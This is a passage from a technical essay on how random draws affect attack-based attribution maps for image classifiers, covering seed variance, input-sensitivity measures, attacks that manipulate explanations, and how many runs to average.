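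Average quality still appears to be insensitive to the seed, as Zhu and colleagues concluded, which is useful for comparing methods. Within AttEXplore+, the average insertion score on Inception-v3 ranges from 0.3952 with SIA to 0.5335 with MIG, a gap too large for any plausible seed effect to produce. Yavari and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that averages are stable. They ran FAMPE with its frequency split disabled, which should make it equivalent to AttEXplore, and its average scores came within 0.0026 of AttEXplore's on all five architectures. The two programs presumably used different noise, since one uses a Fourier transform and the other, judging by its equation, a cosine transform.

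Comparisons between close scores are less reliable. On ResNet-50, where AttEXplore++ uses GRA, GRA scored 0.4377 and MIG 0.4348. If GRA's scores for single images varied as much as LIME's, the difference of 0.0029 would be only about twice the standard deviation due to the seed. GRA would probably still score higher in another run, but three seeds are weak evidence for that.

Zhu and colleagues apply the phrase "stability and reliability" to attribution performance, which is accurate if performance means the average score. The phrase doesn't extend to the individual map that a doctor or an auditor would look at. They didn't compare the three maps that the test produced for every image, model and attack, though they could have computed a rank correlation between them without running any attacks again.

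### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Searches of arXiv found no study that compares individual attack-based maps across seeds, though one may exist elsewhere. The most closely related recent papers measure something else.

Some studies vary the training of the network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compares maps from networks that were trained with different random draws but predict the same class for the same input. The maps generally overlapped more when the order of the training data or the dropout draws changed than when the initial weights changed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also retrains its models with several seeds. The maps can vary between seeds, but the paper shows that the correlations it computes from them remain fairly stable. That is enough for its purpose, which depends on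 the correlations, but it doesn't show how much any one map changes. Both papers compare explanations of different networks, so neither measures how much the map for a single network varies from run to run.

Recent work on attack-based methods still relies on scores. *ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that combines 17 attribution methods, including attack-based ones. Its metrics are insertion and deletion scores, the rise and drop in the model's confidence, a score called INFD, and computing time. None of these metrics compares maps between runs. The toolkit is also meant to help users select the "most robust and faithful explanations" by metrics such as insertion and deletion, which would rate the two dog maps as equally good without showing that they differ.

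Yavari and colleagues come closer to a full statistical treatment by resampling their 1,000 images 10,000 times to put confidence intervals on the differences between FAMPE and AttEXplore. If each image has its own random draws, these intervals also include the effect of chance on the average, because the noise in each map is part of the spread between images. But with only one map per image and method, we can't tell whether an image scored low because it is hard to explain or because of an unlucky draw.

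Computing time can't be the main obstacle to a proper measurement. On VGG-16 with one RTX 4090 graphics card, Yavari and colleagues timed AttEXplore at 0.292 seconds per image and AGI at 1.073 seconds. Running 1,000 images with ten seeds each would take about 49 minutes with AttEXplore or three hours with AGI, and either method would give 45 pairs of maps to compare for every image.

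## Testing sensitivity to small input changes without mistaking chance for sensitivity

To test a map's input sensitivity, a researcher changes the image slightly, checks that the prediction stays the same, and measures the distance between the old and new maps. With a deterministic method, any difference must come from the change to the image. A random method would have given a different map even for the unchanged image, so the researcher can mistake run-to-run variation for sensitivity.

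### Three measures of sensitivity

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses three established measures. Let $A(x)$ be the map for input $x$, and let $x'$ be any image in which no value differs from $x$ by more than a small radius $r$. Max sensitivity is the largest distance between the two maps:

$$\mathrm{MS}(x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le r}\|A(x')-A(x)\|_2$$

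The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences. The local Lipschitz constant divides the change of the map by the change of the input, and relative input stability does the same with proportional changes:

$$\mathrm{LLC}(x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le r}\frac{\|A(x')-A(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2},\qquad \mathrm{RIS}(x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le r}\frac{\|A(x')-A(x)\|_2/\|A(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2/\|x\|_2}$$

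Lower values mean a more stable map on all three measures, including relative input stability, despite its name. A relative input stability of 10 means that a 1% change in the image can change the map by 10%. Doubling every attribution value in a method's maps doubles the first two measures but leaves relative input stability unchanged.

None of the formulas requires the prediction to stay the same, so the user has to check that separately. Otherwise, a high value may come from an $x'$ that the network assigns to a different class, in which case the map should change.

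### Random sampling and worst-case search

Nobody can try every $x'$ within the radius. Drawing some at random and keeping the largest value takes the least computation, but random perturbations can easily miss the directions that change the map most. Suppose the map of a 224 by 224 colour image responds to only one direction among the 150,528 dimensions of the input. A random perturbation typically has 1/388 of its length in that direction (388 is the square root of 150,528), so the test would find about 1/388 of the true maximum. Real maps respond to many directions, which makes the gap smaller.

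The alternative is to search for the worst case with an attack aimed at the map instead of the prediction. The attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tries to maximize the difference between the maps of the original and altered images, while limiting the change to each pixel value and keeping the predicted label the same. It takes signed gradient steps, like BIM, but follows the gradient of the difference between the maps. It returns the image whose map changed the most, chosen from all the steps that kept the original label.

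Ghorbani and colleagues built three versions of the attack. The first lowers the share of credit on the pixels that originally ranked highest, the second moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrates credit in a region the attacker chooses. All three have to differentiate the map. Because the map already consists of gradients, this requires second derivatives, which in a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist. The researchers therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search and tested the resulting images on the original network.

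They ran 300 steps per image, using 512 ImageNet photographs for the main test, and attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. In their examples, changing pixel values by at most 8 moved the highlighted area to parts of the picture that a person wouldn't consider important. They worry that a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose different places for two scans that look identical and get the same diagnosis.

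Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. With $g(x)$ for the network's outputs and $A^*$ for the map the attacker wants, their attack minimizes

$$\|A(x')-A^*\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In one example, a slightly altered photograph of a dog produces the map of a cat. Dombrowski and colleagues tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, later manipulated maps in this way without access to the network's gradients.

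Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the result to curvature. The images that give the same output form a surface in pixel space, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it greatly changes the gradient's direction while the output stays constant. They prove, for softplus networks, that the normalized gradient changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance moved along the surface. A ReLU network's surface has kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

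The maps in both studies are deterministic, so random draws can't explain these results. The curvature is a property of the network, so high input sensitivity doesn't show that a method misrepresents the network.

### One study with both kinds of test

The ERIG paper applies random sampling and worst-case search to the same methods. ERIG, the method it proposes, divides each change in the output among the pixels with weights proportional to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ and $\tau$ is usually 3. For the random test, the researchers drew 50 perturbations for each of 100 ImageNet images, changing the input values by uniform random amounts of up to 0.1.

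The worst-case search uses the same radius and runs 100 signed gradient steps from each of three random starting points, one very close to the image and two anywhere within the radius. It maximizes the angle between the old and new maps, with a penalty if another class scores higher than the predicted one. If the final image still has a different label, the program shrinks the perturbation until the predicted label returns.

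| Network and method | Max sensitivity, random | Max sensitivity, search | Relative stability, random | Relative stability, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 2.040 | 30.3 | 117.3 |
| ResNet101, IDGI | 0.0100 | 0.0334 | 18.7 | 65.5 |
| ResNet101, ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.00013 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| EfficientNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.346 | 1.270 | 18.8 | 65.0 |
| EfficientNet, IDGI | 0.0040 | 0.0254 | 12.7 | 77.8 |
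| EfficientNet, ERIG | 0.000067 | 0.00090 | 1.27 | 14.2 |

IDGI weights pixels by their squared gradients. ERIG has the lowest values in every column for both networks, so the paper's ranking holds under the harder test, though ERIG's lead is sometimes smaller. On EfficientNet, the search raised max sensitivity about fourfold for Integrated Gradients and thirteenfold for ERIG, so ERIG's advantage over Integrated Gradients in relative stability fell from a factor of 15 to less than 5.

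The size of ERIG's advantage also depends on the measure. In the random test on ResNet101, ERIG beats the next-best method by a factor of 116 on max sensitivity but only about 12 on relative stability, which doesn't depend on the scale of the maps. ERIG's weights also stay close to equal unless some squared gradients are large compared with $\tau$, and a nearly uniform map can't change much. Still, ERIG's maps overlap the objects in the pictures better than the other methods' maps do, so they aren't empty.

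The local Lipschitz constant adds almost no information to this test, because in so many dimensions nearly all uniform perturbations have the same length. For a 224 by 224 image, that length is about $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528/3}\approx 22.4$. Dividing the 0.687 for Integrated Gradients by 22.4 gives 0.0307, the value in the paper.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, is the only random method in the uniform test, and the search didn't include it. Its max sensitivity on ResNet101 is 0.139. If the program drew new noise for each perturbed image, some of that value comes from run-to-run variation rather than sensitivity to the perturbation.

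### What the distance between two random maps contains

Let $m(x)$ be the expected map for $x$, and let $V(x)$ be the average squared distance between a single run's map and $m(x)$. This is the per-pixel variance added up over all pixels. A single map for each image is then

$$A(x)=m(x)+e,\qquad A(x')=m(x')+e'$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are random errors that average to zero. The difference between the maps is the difference between the expected maps plus $e-e'$. Squaring its length produces the squares of the separate parts and some cross products. If the two runs use independent draws, every cross product averages to zero, which leaves

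$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A(x)-A(x')\|^2=\|m(x)-m(x')\|^2+V(x)+V(x')$$

Only the first term is input sensitivity. The other two would be there even if the image hadn't changed.

Suppose the expected map shifts by 0.1, and each map has a variance of 0.5. The expected squared distance is $0.01+0.5+0.5=1.01$, and 99% of it comes from chance. The typical distance is the square root, 1.005, about ten times the true shift. A second method with the same variance but half the true shift would have an expected squared distance of 1.0025. A test with independent draws could hardly distinguish the two methods, although the first is twice as sensitive.

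Dividing by the size of the input change makes this worse, because the true shift shrinks with the input change but the variance doesn't. In the next table, the expected map moves exactly as far as the input, so the correct ratio is always 1.

| Input change | True shift of the map | Typical measured distance | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 100 |
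| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

The ratio has no upper limit, so a local Lipschitz constant computed from single runs mainly reflects how small the perturbations were and provides almost no information about the method.

The ratio can also keep growing as the inputs get closer when the method involves no randomness. The plain gradient of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ jumps from 1 to 0 at $x=1$, so comparing $x=0.99$ with $x=1.01$ gives a ratio of 50, and comparing 0.999 with 1.001 gives 500. To tell a real jump from run-to-run variation, the user has to run the method twice on the same image.

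### Controls, shared draws and averages

This same-input control is the simplest remedy. The user computes several maps for $x$ and several for $x'$, all with independent draws, and compares the distances between the two groups with the distances within each group. If the method is deterministic, the distances within each group are zero. The control also works with rank correlation, SSIM or top-$k$ overlap, for which the variance formula doesn't hold.

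With Euclidean distances, the user can subtract the part due to chance. The average squared distance between two runs on $x$ is $2V(x)$, so half of it estimates $V(x)$, and the same goes for $x'$. In the example, $1.01-0.5-0.5$ leaves 0.01, the square of the true shift. Running the control on both images is worthwhile because their variances may differ. The estimate can be slightly negative when the true shift is small, which means that no shift could be distinguished from chance.

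How many runs this takes depends on the kind of randomness. If the noise is independent in each of 50,176 pixels, the errors largely even out within a single map, and the squared distance is 1.01, give or take about 0.006, so a few runs are enough. But if one coin toss chooses between two very different maps, the squared distance is sometimes near 0 and sometimes near 2, and detecting a contribution of 0.01 would take tens of thousands of pairs. AttEXplore may be closer to the first case and AGI to the second.

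Sharing the draws helps most in the coin-toss case, because a toss used for both $x$ and $x'$ can't create a difference between their maps. More generally, if the errors in the two maps have equal variance $V$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance part falls from $2V$ to $2V(1-\rho)$. In the example, a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 1 to 0.1, and 0.99 reduces it to 0.01.

Setting the same seed before computing each map usually gives both images the same random draws, but the program must use the same number of random values in the same order for both. If it puts $x$ and $x'$ into one batch, they will probably receive different noise. In AGI, drawing the list of false classes once and passing it to both runs is safer.

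Averaging maps before comparing them works even when the draws can't be shared. Averaging $R$ maps for each image reduces the chance part to $2V/R$. In the example, ten runs per image leave an expected squared distance of 0.11, of which 91% is still chance. With 100 runs the total is 0.02 and chance accounts for half, and with 1,000 runs it accounts for about 9%. Combining this many runs with many perturbations takes a lot of computation. The ERIG paper gives a figure of a million model evaluations for testing 100 images, with 50 perturbations each and 200 points per path, using a single run per image.

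### Maximum values and what they bound

All three sensitivity measures take a maximum over many perturbed images, so chance variation can inflate them. Suppose a map has a single pixel whose expected value doesn't depend on the input, and each comparison uses two fresh runs whose difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average absolute difference is about 0.8, but the largest of 50 such differences is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.4. The measured sensitivity therefore grows with the number of perturbations tried, even though the expected map doesn't change with the input.

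The inflation is smaller in a map with many independently noisy pixels, because the distances between runs are then all nearly equal, but each distance still contains the full variance of both maps. A search that compares single runs has the same problem, because it may choose an $x'$ whose map was far away by chance. Choosing $x'$ with one set of runs and then measuring the distance again with a fresh set avoids this.

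Without random draws, the test can underestimate sensitivity instead, because a search may miss the largest change. Random restarts make a miss less likely but can't rule it out. For ERIG on ResNet101, for example, the search reached a relative stability value of 1.03, while 50 random perturbations within the same radius reached 1.07. The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, since the search keeps the label fixed and maximizes the angle between the maps rather than the relative stability ratio. But a complete search for the largest ratio would have found a value at least as high as random sampling did on the same images.

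A worst-case search gives a lower bound on the true maximum sensitivity of a deterministic map. With single runs of a random map, the reported value may not be a lower bound, because chance can push it above the true maximum for the expected map.

Wang and Kong, in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, calculate an upper bound on how much the map can change. They treat the map as a linear function of the input near $x$. Under this approximation, a perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ can move the map by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest singular value of its matrix of derivatives, which is the most that matrix can stretch any vector, relative to the vector's length. If the limit applies to each pixel instead, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), so Wang and Kong use looser bounds. They report that their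 bounds held in more than 10 million attacks.

This is useful evidence, but the guarantee depends on assuming linearity. Wang and Kong replace ReLU with softplus to get usable second derivatives, and a map that jumps at a kink isn't linear there. A low upper bound and a high search result would together confine the true maximum to a narrow range if that assumption is accurate within the chosen radius.

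### Random perturbations that look like attacks

A similarity measure can also make a map look fragile when it has barely moved. In 2024, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that under common measures such as top-$k$ overlap, a random perturbation can appear as damaging as an attack designed to change the map. The randomness here is in the change to the image, and the attribution methods they tested, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, make no random draws.

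Top-$k$ overlap counts only pixels that are in the top $k$ of both maps, so even a one-pixel shift can lower it. Kamath and colleagues therefore count a top pixel as matched if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map. They tested this on ImageNet with a normally trained ResNet50, randomly raising or lowering every input value. For Integrated Gradients, the ordinary overlap between the maps before and after the change was 0.26, and 0.71 with a three-pixel tolerance. For plain gradients, the figures were 0.38 and 0.79.

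The tolerant measure needs its own reference level, which can be high. With a tolerance of three pixels, each top pixel matches anything in a 7 by 7 window. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, their windows would cover about 62% of it, so an unrelated map would score about 0.62. Top pixels usually cluster, which lowers the figure, but a score of 0.71 may still be much weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

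Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps made before and after a perturbation, and counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with the tolerant measure. This broad category included people who saw no difference, people who saw a difference but could relate both maps to the image, and people who preferred the perturbed map. The survey supports the idea that small shifts affect people's judgments less than they affect top-$k$ overlap, but it doesn't show how much tolerance is right.

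This finding weakens attack results that rely only on a drop in top-$k$ overlap. Ghorbani and colleagues included random sign changes as a baseline for this reason, and any claim that a designed attack is especially harmful needs such a comparison. The objection applies much less to Dombrowski and colleagues' results, because a random perturbation has practically no chance of turning the map for a dog image into the map for a chosen cat image.

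### Does excessive randomness make maps over-sensitive?

Zhu and colleagues claimed that too much randomness may make attribution results overly sensitive to input perturbations. They are right about what a user will see in single runs with independent draws, where two nearly identical images can receive very different maps and the difference grows with the method's variance. But most of that difference may occur even if the image doesn't change, and it doesn't follow that the expected map is overly sensitive.

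The two-feature loss from the earlier sign-flip example, $x_1+0.1x_2+8x_1x_2-6x_2^2$, allows a comparison of all these quantities. The attack takes two signed steps of 0.1 from the input. The noisy version adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the gradient for $x_2$ in the first step only. Each input change raises $x_2$ by 0.01, either from 0 to 0.01 or from 0.02 to 0.03, with $x_1=0$. For the noisy single runs, the table gives the root-mean-square distance.

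| Comparison | $x_2$ from 0 to 0.01 | $x_2$ from 0.02 to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic attack | 0.215 | 0.016 |
| Noisy attack, independent draws | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Noisy attack, same-input control (both inputs) | 0.154 | 0.118 |
| Noisy attack, shared draws | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| Noisy attack, expected maps | 0.043 | 0.024 |

In the right-hand column, the noisy attack appears more than seven times as sensitive as the deterministic one. The control gives almost the same distance as the noisy attack, so nearly all of that distance is due to chance. The expected map moves by only 0.024, which is still somewhat more than the deterministic map moves.

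The left-hand column shows the opposite effect. The gradient for $x_2$ falls from 0.1 to −0.02, so the deterministic attack takes its first step in the other direction and produces a very different map. Noise turns this switch into a gradual change in the probability of each direction, and the expected map moves only a fifth as far as the deterministic one. Randomness has made the expected map less sensitive where the deterministic map was most sensitive, and slightly more sensitive elsewhere.

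The table also shows that, even with shared draws, the typical distance between paired maps stays well above the shift of the expected map, because the same noise can still send the two inputs in different directions. To estimate that shift, the user has to average the differences between the paired maps pixel by pixel before computing the length of the averaged difference.

Experiments with other random methods don't support the general claim either. Dombrowski and colleagues found SmoothGrad substantially harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed gradient. In the uniform test on ResNet101, SmoothGrad did better than Integrated Gradients on max sensitivity (0.139 against 0.687) but worse on relative stability (102.3 against 30.3). That comparison is hard to interpret because the two methods differ in more than their randomness.

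Text classifiers provide a closer comparison. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, replaced words in sentences with others of similar meaning, searching for the substitutions that changed the explanation most while keeping the predicted label. With one word replaced in sentences from the SST-2 collection and BERT as the classifier, the rank correlations between the explanations before and after were:

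| Method | Random draws | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.71 |
| Leave-one-out | No | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.55 |
| Plain gradient | No | 0.48 |

LIME, a random method, was the most stable of the five, and SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient it averages. If these methods drew fresh samples for each sentence, their figures also include run-to-run variation, and their expected explanations may be more stable than the table shows. So random methods aren't necessarily more sensitive than deterministic ones, although LIME differs from the others in many other ways.

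None of these experiments tested AGI, AttEXplore or another attack-based method. To test the claim for AttEXplore, a researcher could run it at several noise levels, average many maps for $x$ and $x'$ at each level, and subtract the part of the difference between the averages that is still due to chance. The claim would hold for the expected map if the remaining shift, relative to the size of the map, grew with the noise. If only the distances between single runs grew, the extra noise would have increased only run-to-run variation.

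## Choosing how much randomness to use and how many runs to average

Most of these attacks use noise and random transformations to make the attack respond to a neighbourhood of the image instead of the quirks of one decision boundary. Removing the random draws would eliminate the variation they cause in the maps, but it would also lose this benefit. A user therefore has to decide how large a neighbourhood the explanation should cover, and then how many draws to average over it.

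### Whether the noise improves the maps

Zhu, Chen and colleagues compared AttEXplore with a version labelled "NoAttack", which presumably omits the noisy copies. The full method raised the average insertion score from 0.396 to 0.464 on Inception-v3, from 0.258 to 0.402 on ResNet-50 and from 0.212 to 0.310 on VGG-16. Deletion scores also improved.

Some of the attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested in their AttEXplore+ experiments differ mainly in one ingredient. The table gives the change in average insertion score when that ingredient is added.

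| Change of attack | Main addition | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM to PGD | Random start | +0.001 | +0.030 | +0.026 | +0.084 | +0.011 |
| BIM to DIM | Random resizing | +0.026 | +0.055 | +0.026 | −0.061 | +0.004 |
| BIM to SIA | Random transformations | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.006 | −0.002 | +0.006 |
| MIM to GRA | Random neighbouring points | +0.078 | +0.152 | +0.102 | +0.230 | +0.084 |
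| MIM to MIG | Average gradient along a line, no random draws | +0.115 | +0.149 | +0.125 | +0.119 | +0.172 |

Randomness helps in most of these comparisons, but random resizing lowered the insertion score on MaxViT-T and worsened the deletion score on all five networks. GRA and MIG produced the largest gains, and MIG makes no random draws. Both combine gradients computed at several points, which suggests that averaging matters more than randomness. However, GRA also adjusts its step size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

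MIG may also have produced one of the published results for AttEXplore++. Zhu and colleagues write that AttEXplore++ uses GRA on VGG16, but its reported scores on VGG16 (0.3494 and 0.0239) exactly match MIG's, so that result probably involved no randomness.

### The AttEXplore+ parameter sweeps

Zhu and colleagues also varied three parameters that affect the amount of randomness. The diversity probability is the chance of a random transformation, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit, and $\beta$ sets how far GRA's neighbouring points may lie from the image.

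| Parameter and values | Attack and network | Insertion as the value rises | Deletion as the value rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity probability: 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | AttEXplore, DIM and TIM on ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT-B/16 | Better | Worse |
| | AttEXplore on Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T | Worse | Worse |
| | DIM and TIM on Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T | Generally better | Worse, then better |
| $\epsilon$: 8, 16, 24 | PGD and SIA | Mostly better | Mostly better |
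| | AttEXplore on the three convolutional networks | Worse overall | Worse overall |
| $\beta$: 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | GRA on the three convolutional networks | Better | Worse |
| | GRA on the two transformers | Better | Better |

More randomness clearly hurt the original AttEXplore on Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T, where both insertion and deletion scores got worse. On ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT-B/16, one score improved and the other got worse. Zhu and colleagues recommend a high diversity probability for these three networks, arguing that insertion scores matter more and are much larger than deletion scores. Prioritizing insertion is a defensible preference, but the difference in size doesn't support the recommendation because the two scores measure different things.

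The result for $\epsilon$ conflicts with the original AttEXplore paper. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested the same three values on the same three convolutional networks and found that insertion scores rose with $\epsilon$ every time, for example from 0.3962 to 0.4071 on ResNet-50. Deletion scores were slightly lower at 24 than at 8. Neither paper explains the difference. The parameter also affects attacks differently. In PGD, raising $\epsilon$ widens the random start and allows a longer path, whereas in AttEXplore's equation it sets the size of the pixel noise. A better score at a higher $\epsilon$ may therefore be unrelated to randomness.

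For GRA, insertion was still rising at $\beta = 4.0$, the largest value in the sweep, so the experiment doesn't locate the best setting. It also leaves out small values of $\beta$, which would show how much the noise contributes.

All three sweeps used a single seed and reported only average scores, so they can help a user choose a setting with good average quality but not one with stable maps.

### SmoothGrad and the square-root rule

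SmoothGrad is the simplest method that averages over noise. It adds Gaussian noise to the image $N$ times, computes the plain gradient each time and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\sigma z_n)$$

Each $z_n$ is a fresh set of standard normal numbers, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Suppose one pixel's gradient has standard deviation $s$ across draws. For independent draws the variances add, so the sum of $N$ gradients has variance $Ns^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, so the average has variance $s^2/N$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt N$.

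Averaging 50 draws reduces the standard deviation to 14% of that of a single draw. Averaging 200 reduces it to 7%, and averaging 800 to 3.5%, so each halving takes four times as much computation.

Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps made from the default 50 draws to maps made from 100 to 800. The maps often looked alike, but their pixel values differed. The total pixel difference between the 50-draw and 800-draw maps was more than five times as large for the standard ResNet-50 as for the adversarially trained version. Fifty draws can therefore be too few to support claims about individual pixels, even when they are enough for a heatmap.

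Averaging more draws doesn't reduce the effect of $\sigma$, because as $N$ grows, the map approaches an expected map that depends on $\sigma$. Bansal and colleagues changed $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.3 and found large changes in the maps of the standard networks. In their ResNet example, a larger $\sigma$ made the standard network's map noisier and the adversarially trained network's map smoother.

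Attack-based methods can average in two places. AttEXplore averages the gradient over $N$ noisy copies at each step, and the user can also average the finished maps from $R$ complete runs. Averaging complete runs gives a better estimate of the method's expected map. Increasing $N$ also changes the expected map, because the attack takes the sign of the averaged gradient before each update.

Average scores hardly react to the number of copies:

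| Copies per step | Inception-v3 insertion | Inception-v3 deletion | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4536 | 0.0282 | 0.2915 | 0.0190 |
| 20 | 0.4644 | 0.0313 | 0.3096 | 0.0237 |
| 60 | 0.4679 | 0.0335 | 0.3107 | 0.0249 |

Zhu, Chen and colleagues conclude that more copies improve the method because both the insertion and deletion scores rise, but a higher deletion score is worse. The gradient from one copy is about 4.5 times as noisy as the average of 20, yet its insertion score is only 2% lower on Inception-v3 and 6% lower on VGG-16, so the number of copies has to be chosen by measuring the maps themselves.

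### From ten pilot runs to a sample size

Suppose someone wants to know what share of the credit the left ear of a dog receives. They first choose a tolerance $\delta$, the largest error that wouldn't matter for their conclusion. Then they run the method ten times with different seeds, add up the ear's credit in each run and compute the standard deviation $s$. The total number of runs they need is

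$$R=\left(\frac{2.26\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

rounded up. If $s$ were known exactly, the factor for 95% confidence would be 1.96. With ten pilot runs it rises to 2.26, the corresponding value of the $t$ distribution, to allow for the uncertainty in $s$.

If the pilot gives $s = 0.15$ and the tolerance is 0.05, then $R = (2.262\times0.15/0.05)^2 \approx 46.05$, which rounds up to 47 runs. The ten pilot runs count towards the total, so 37 more are needed. A tolerance of 0.1 needs 12 runs in total, and a tolerance of 0.01 about 1,150.

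The formula applies to one quantity chosen in advance. For a whole map, it is more useful to know the variance summed over all pixels, which is $V$ in the earlier decomposition of distances between maps. The average of $R$ runs typically lies $\sqrt{V/R}$ from the expected map. If $V$ is half the squared length of the expected map, this error is 10% of the map's length with 50 runs and 5% with 200. Leftover noise adds about $V/10$ to the squared length of a ten-run average, so subtracting that amount gives a better estimate of the expected map's squared length.

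To rank the left ear against the right, the user can take the difference between the two ears in each run and apply the formula to those differences. If the expected difference is zero, as it would be for a method that picks one ear by a coin toss, no number of runs will establish that one ear matters more. The user can then reasonably conclude that the map supports both ears equally, while the spread across runs shows that any single map may favour one of them.

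A pilot can also miss rare outcomes. If 5% of runs produce a completely different map, a pilot of ten runs will include none of them 60% of the time, and $s$ will then be far too small. Recomputing the standard deviation after the full set of runs can reveal this problem, and more runs are needed if it has grown.

### Why Gaussian noise makes the expected gradient less sensitive

Averaging over more draws reduces chance variation. The noise itself can also reduce input sensitivity, and for SmoothGrad there is a simple proof. Let $p_\sigma$ be the Gaussian density with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The expected map is the gradient averaged over all images $y$ near $x$:

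$$m(x)=\int \nabla f(y)\,p_\sigma(y-x)\,dy$$

Now shift the image by a vector $u$ of length $d$. The gradients at each $y$ stay the same, and only their weights change:

$$m(x+u)-m(x)=\int\nabla f(y)\,\big[p_\sigma(y-x-u)-p_\sigma(y-x)\big]\,dy$$

If no gradient is longer than $G$, the length of this difference is at most $G$ times the total absolute difference between the two densities. For two Gaussians of the same shape, that total depends only on the distance between their centres. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, this gives

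$$\|m(x+u)-m(x)\|\le 2G\Big[2\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big]\le\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{Gd}{\sigma}\approx0.8\,\frac{Gd}{\sigma}$$

The last inequality holds because a bell curve is highest at its centre. When the shift is small compared with the noise, the two distributions of noisy images mostly overlap. At $d = 0.1\sigma$ they share 96% of their probability, so only the remaining 4% can produce a difference.

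The plain gradient of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ drops from 1 to 0 between $x = 0.99$ and $x = 1.01$, while the expected SmoothGrad value with $\sigma = 0.1$ falls only from 0.54 to 0.46. The factor of 0.8 can't be lowered in general, because a function whose slope jumps from $+G$ to $-G$ approaches it as the shift shrinks.

For photographs the bound is much weaker than it looks. The shift $d$ is the length of the change across the whole image, so small changes to many pixels add up. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest 8-bit step, gives a length of 0.39. With $\sigma = 0.15$ the bound is then about $2.1G$, which is useless because two gradients no longer than $G$ can't differ by more than $2G$. The actual difference may be far smaller, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

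The bound also limits the absolute change of the map, and noise can shrink the map. A smoothed map may therefore change less in absolute terms but more in proportion to its size. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad did better than Integrated Gradients on max sensitivity but worse on relative stability, as one would expect if this happened.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, state a related theorem for a network with one ReLU layer. The difference between the smoothed network's gradient at an image and its gradient at the closest adversarial example is at most roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$, provided the gradients in between don't become too short. They use this to argue that SmoothGrad is a reasonable substitute for the direction of the nearest decision boundary when finding that boundary takes too much computation. The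 theorem doesn't cover deep networks or a sequence of attack steps.

### What a multi-step attack changes

The proof also applies to the first step of an AttEXplore-like attack if the noise is purely Gaussian and the number of copies is very large. Taking absolute values can't increase the distance between two gradients, so the first step's credit changes by at most the step size times the bound. The argument fails in several ways from the second step on.

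The main problem is sign flips, which can send the attacks on the two images in different directions. Suppose each step changes a pixel value by 0.0063, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.063, and the signs differ for only 1% of the values. These roughly 1,500 differences move the two images 0.49 further apart, nearly eight times the standard deviation of the noise. The bound for the next gradient then exceeds $2G$, which is too large to be useful.

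The noise may also have the wrong form for the proof, which assumes noise that doesn't depend on the image. The same draw of AttEXplore's wave multipliers produces different noise in different images. AGI's random choice of false classes doesn't add noise to the input, so it provides no smoothing of this kind. AGI also stops when the predicted class changes, so a slight shift of the image can add or remove a step.

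Noise can still stabilise an attack's expected map, as it did at one of the two inputs in the earlier two-feature example, but for a real attack the user has to measure the effect.

### Noise that becomes positive credit

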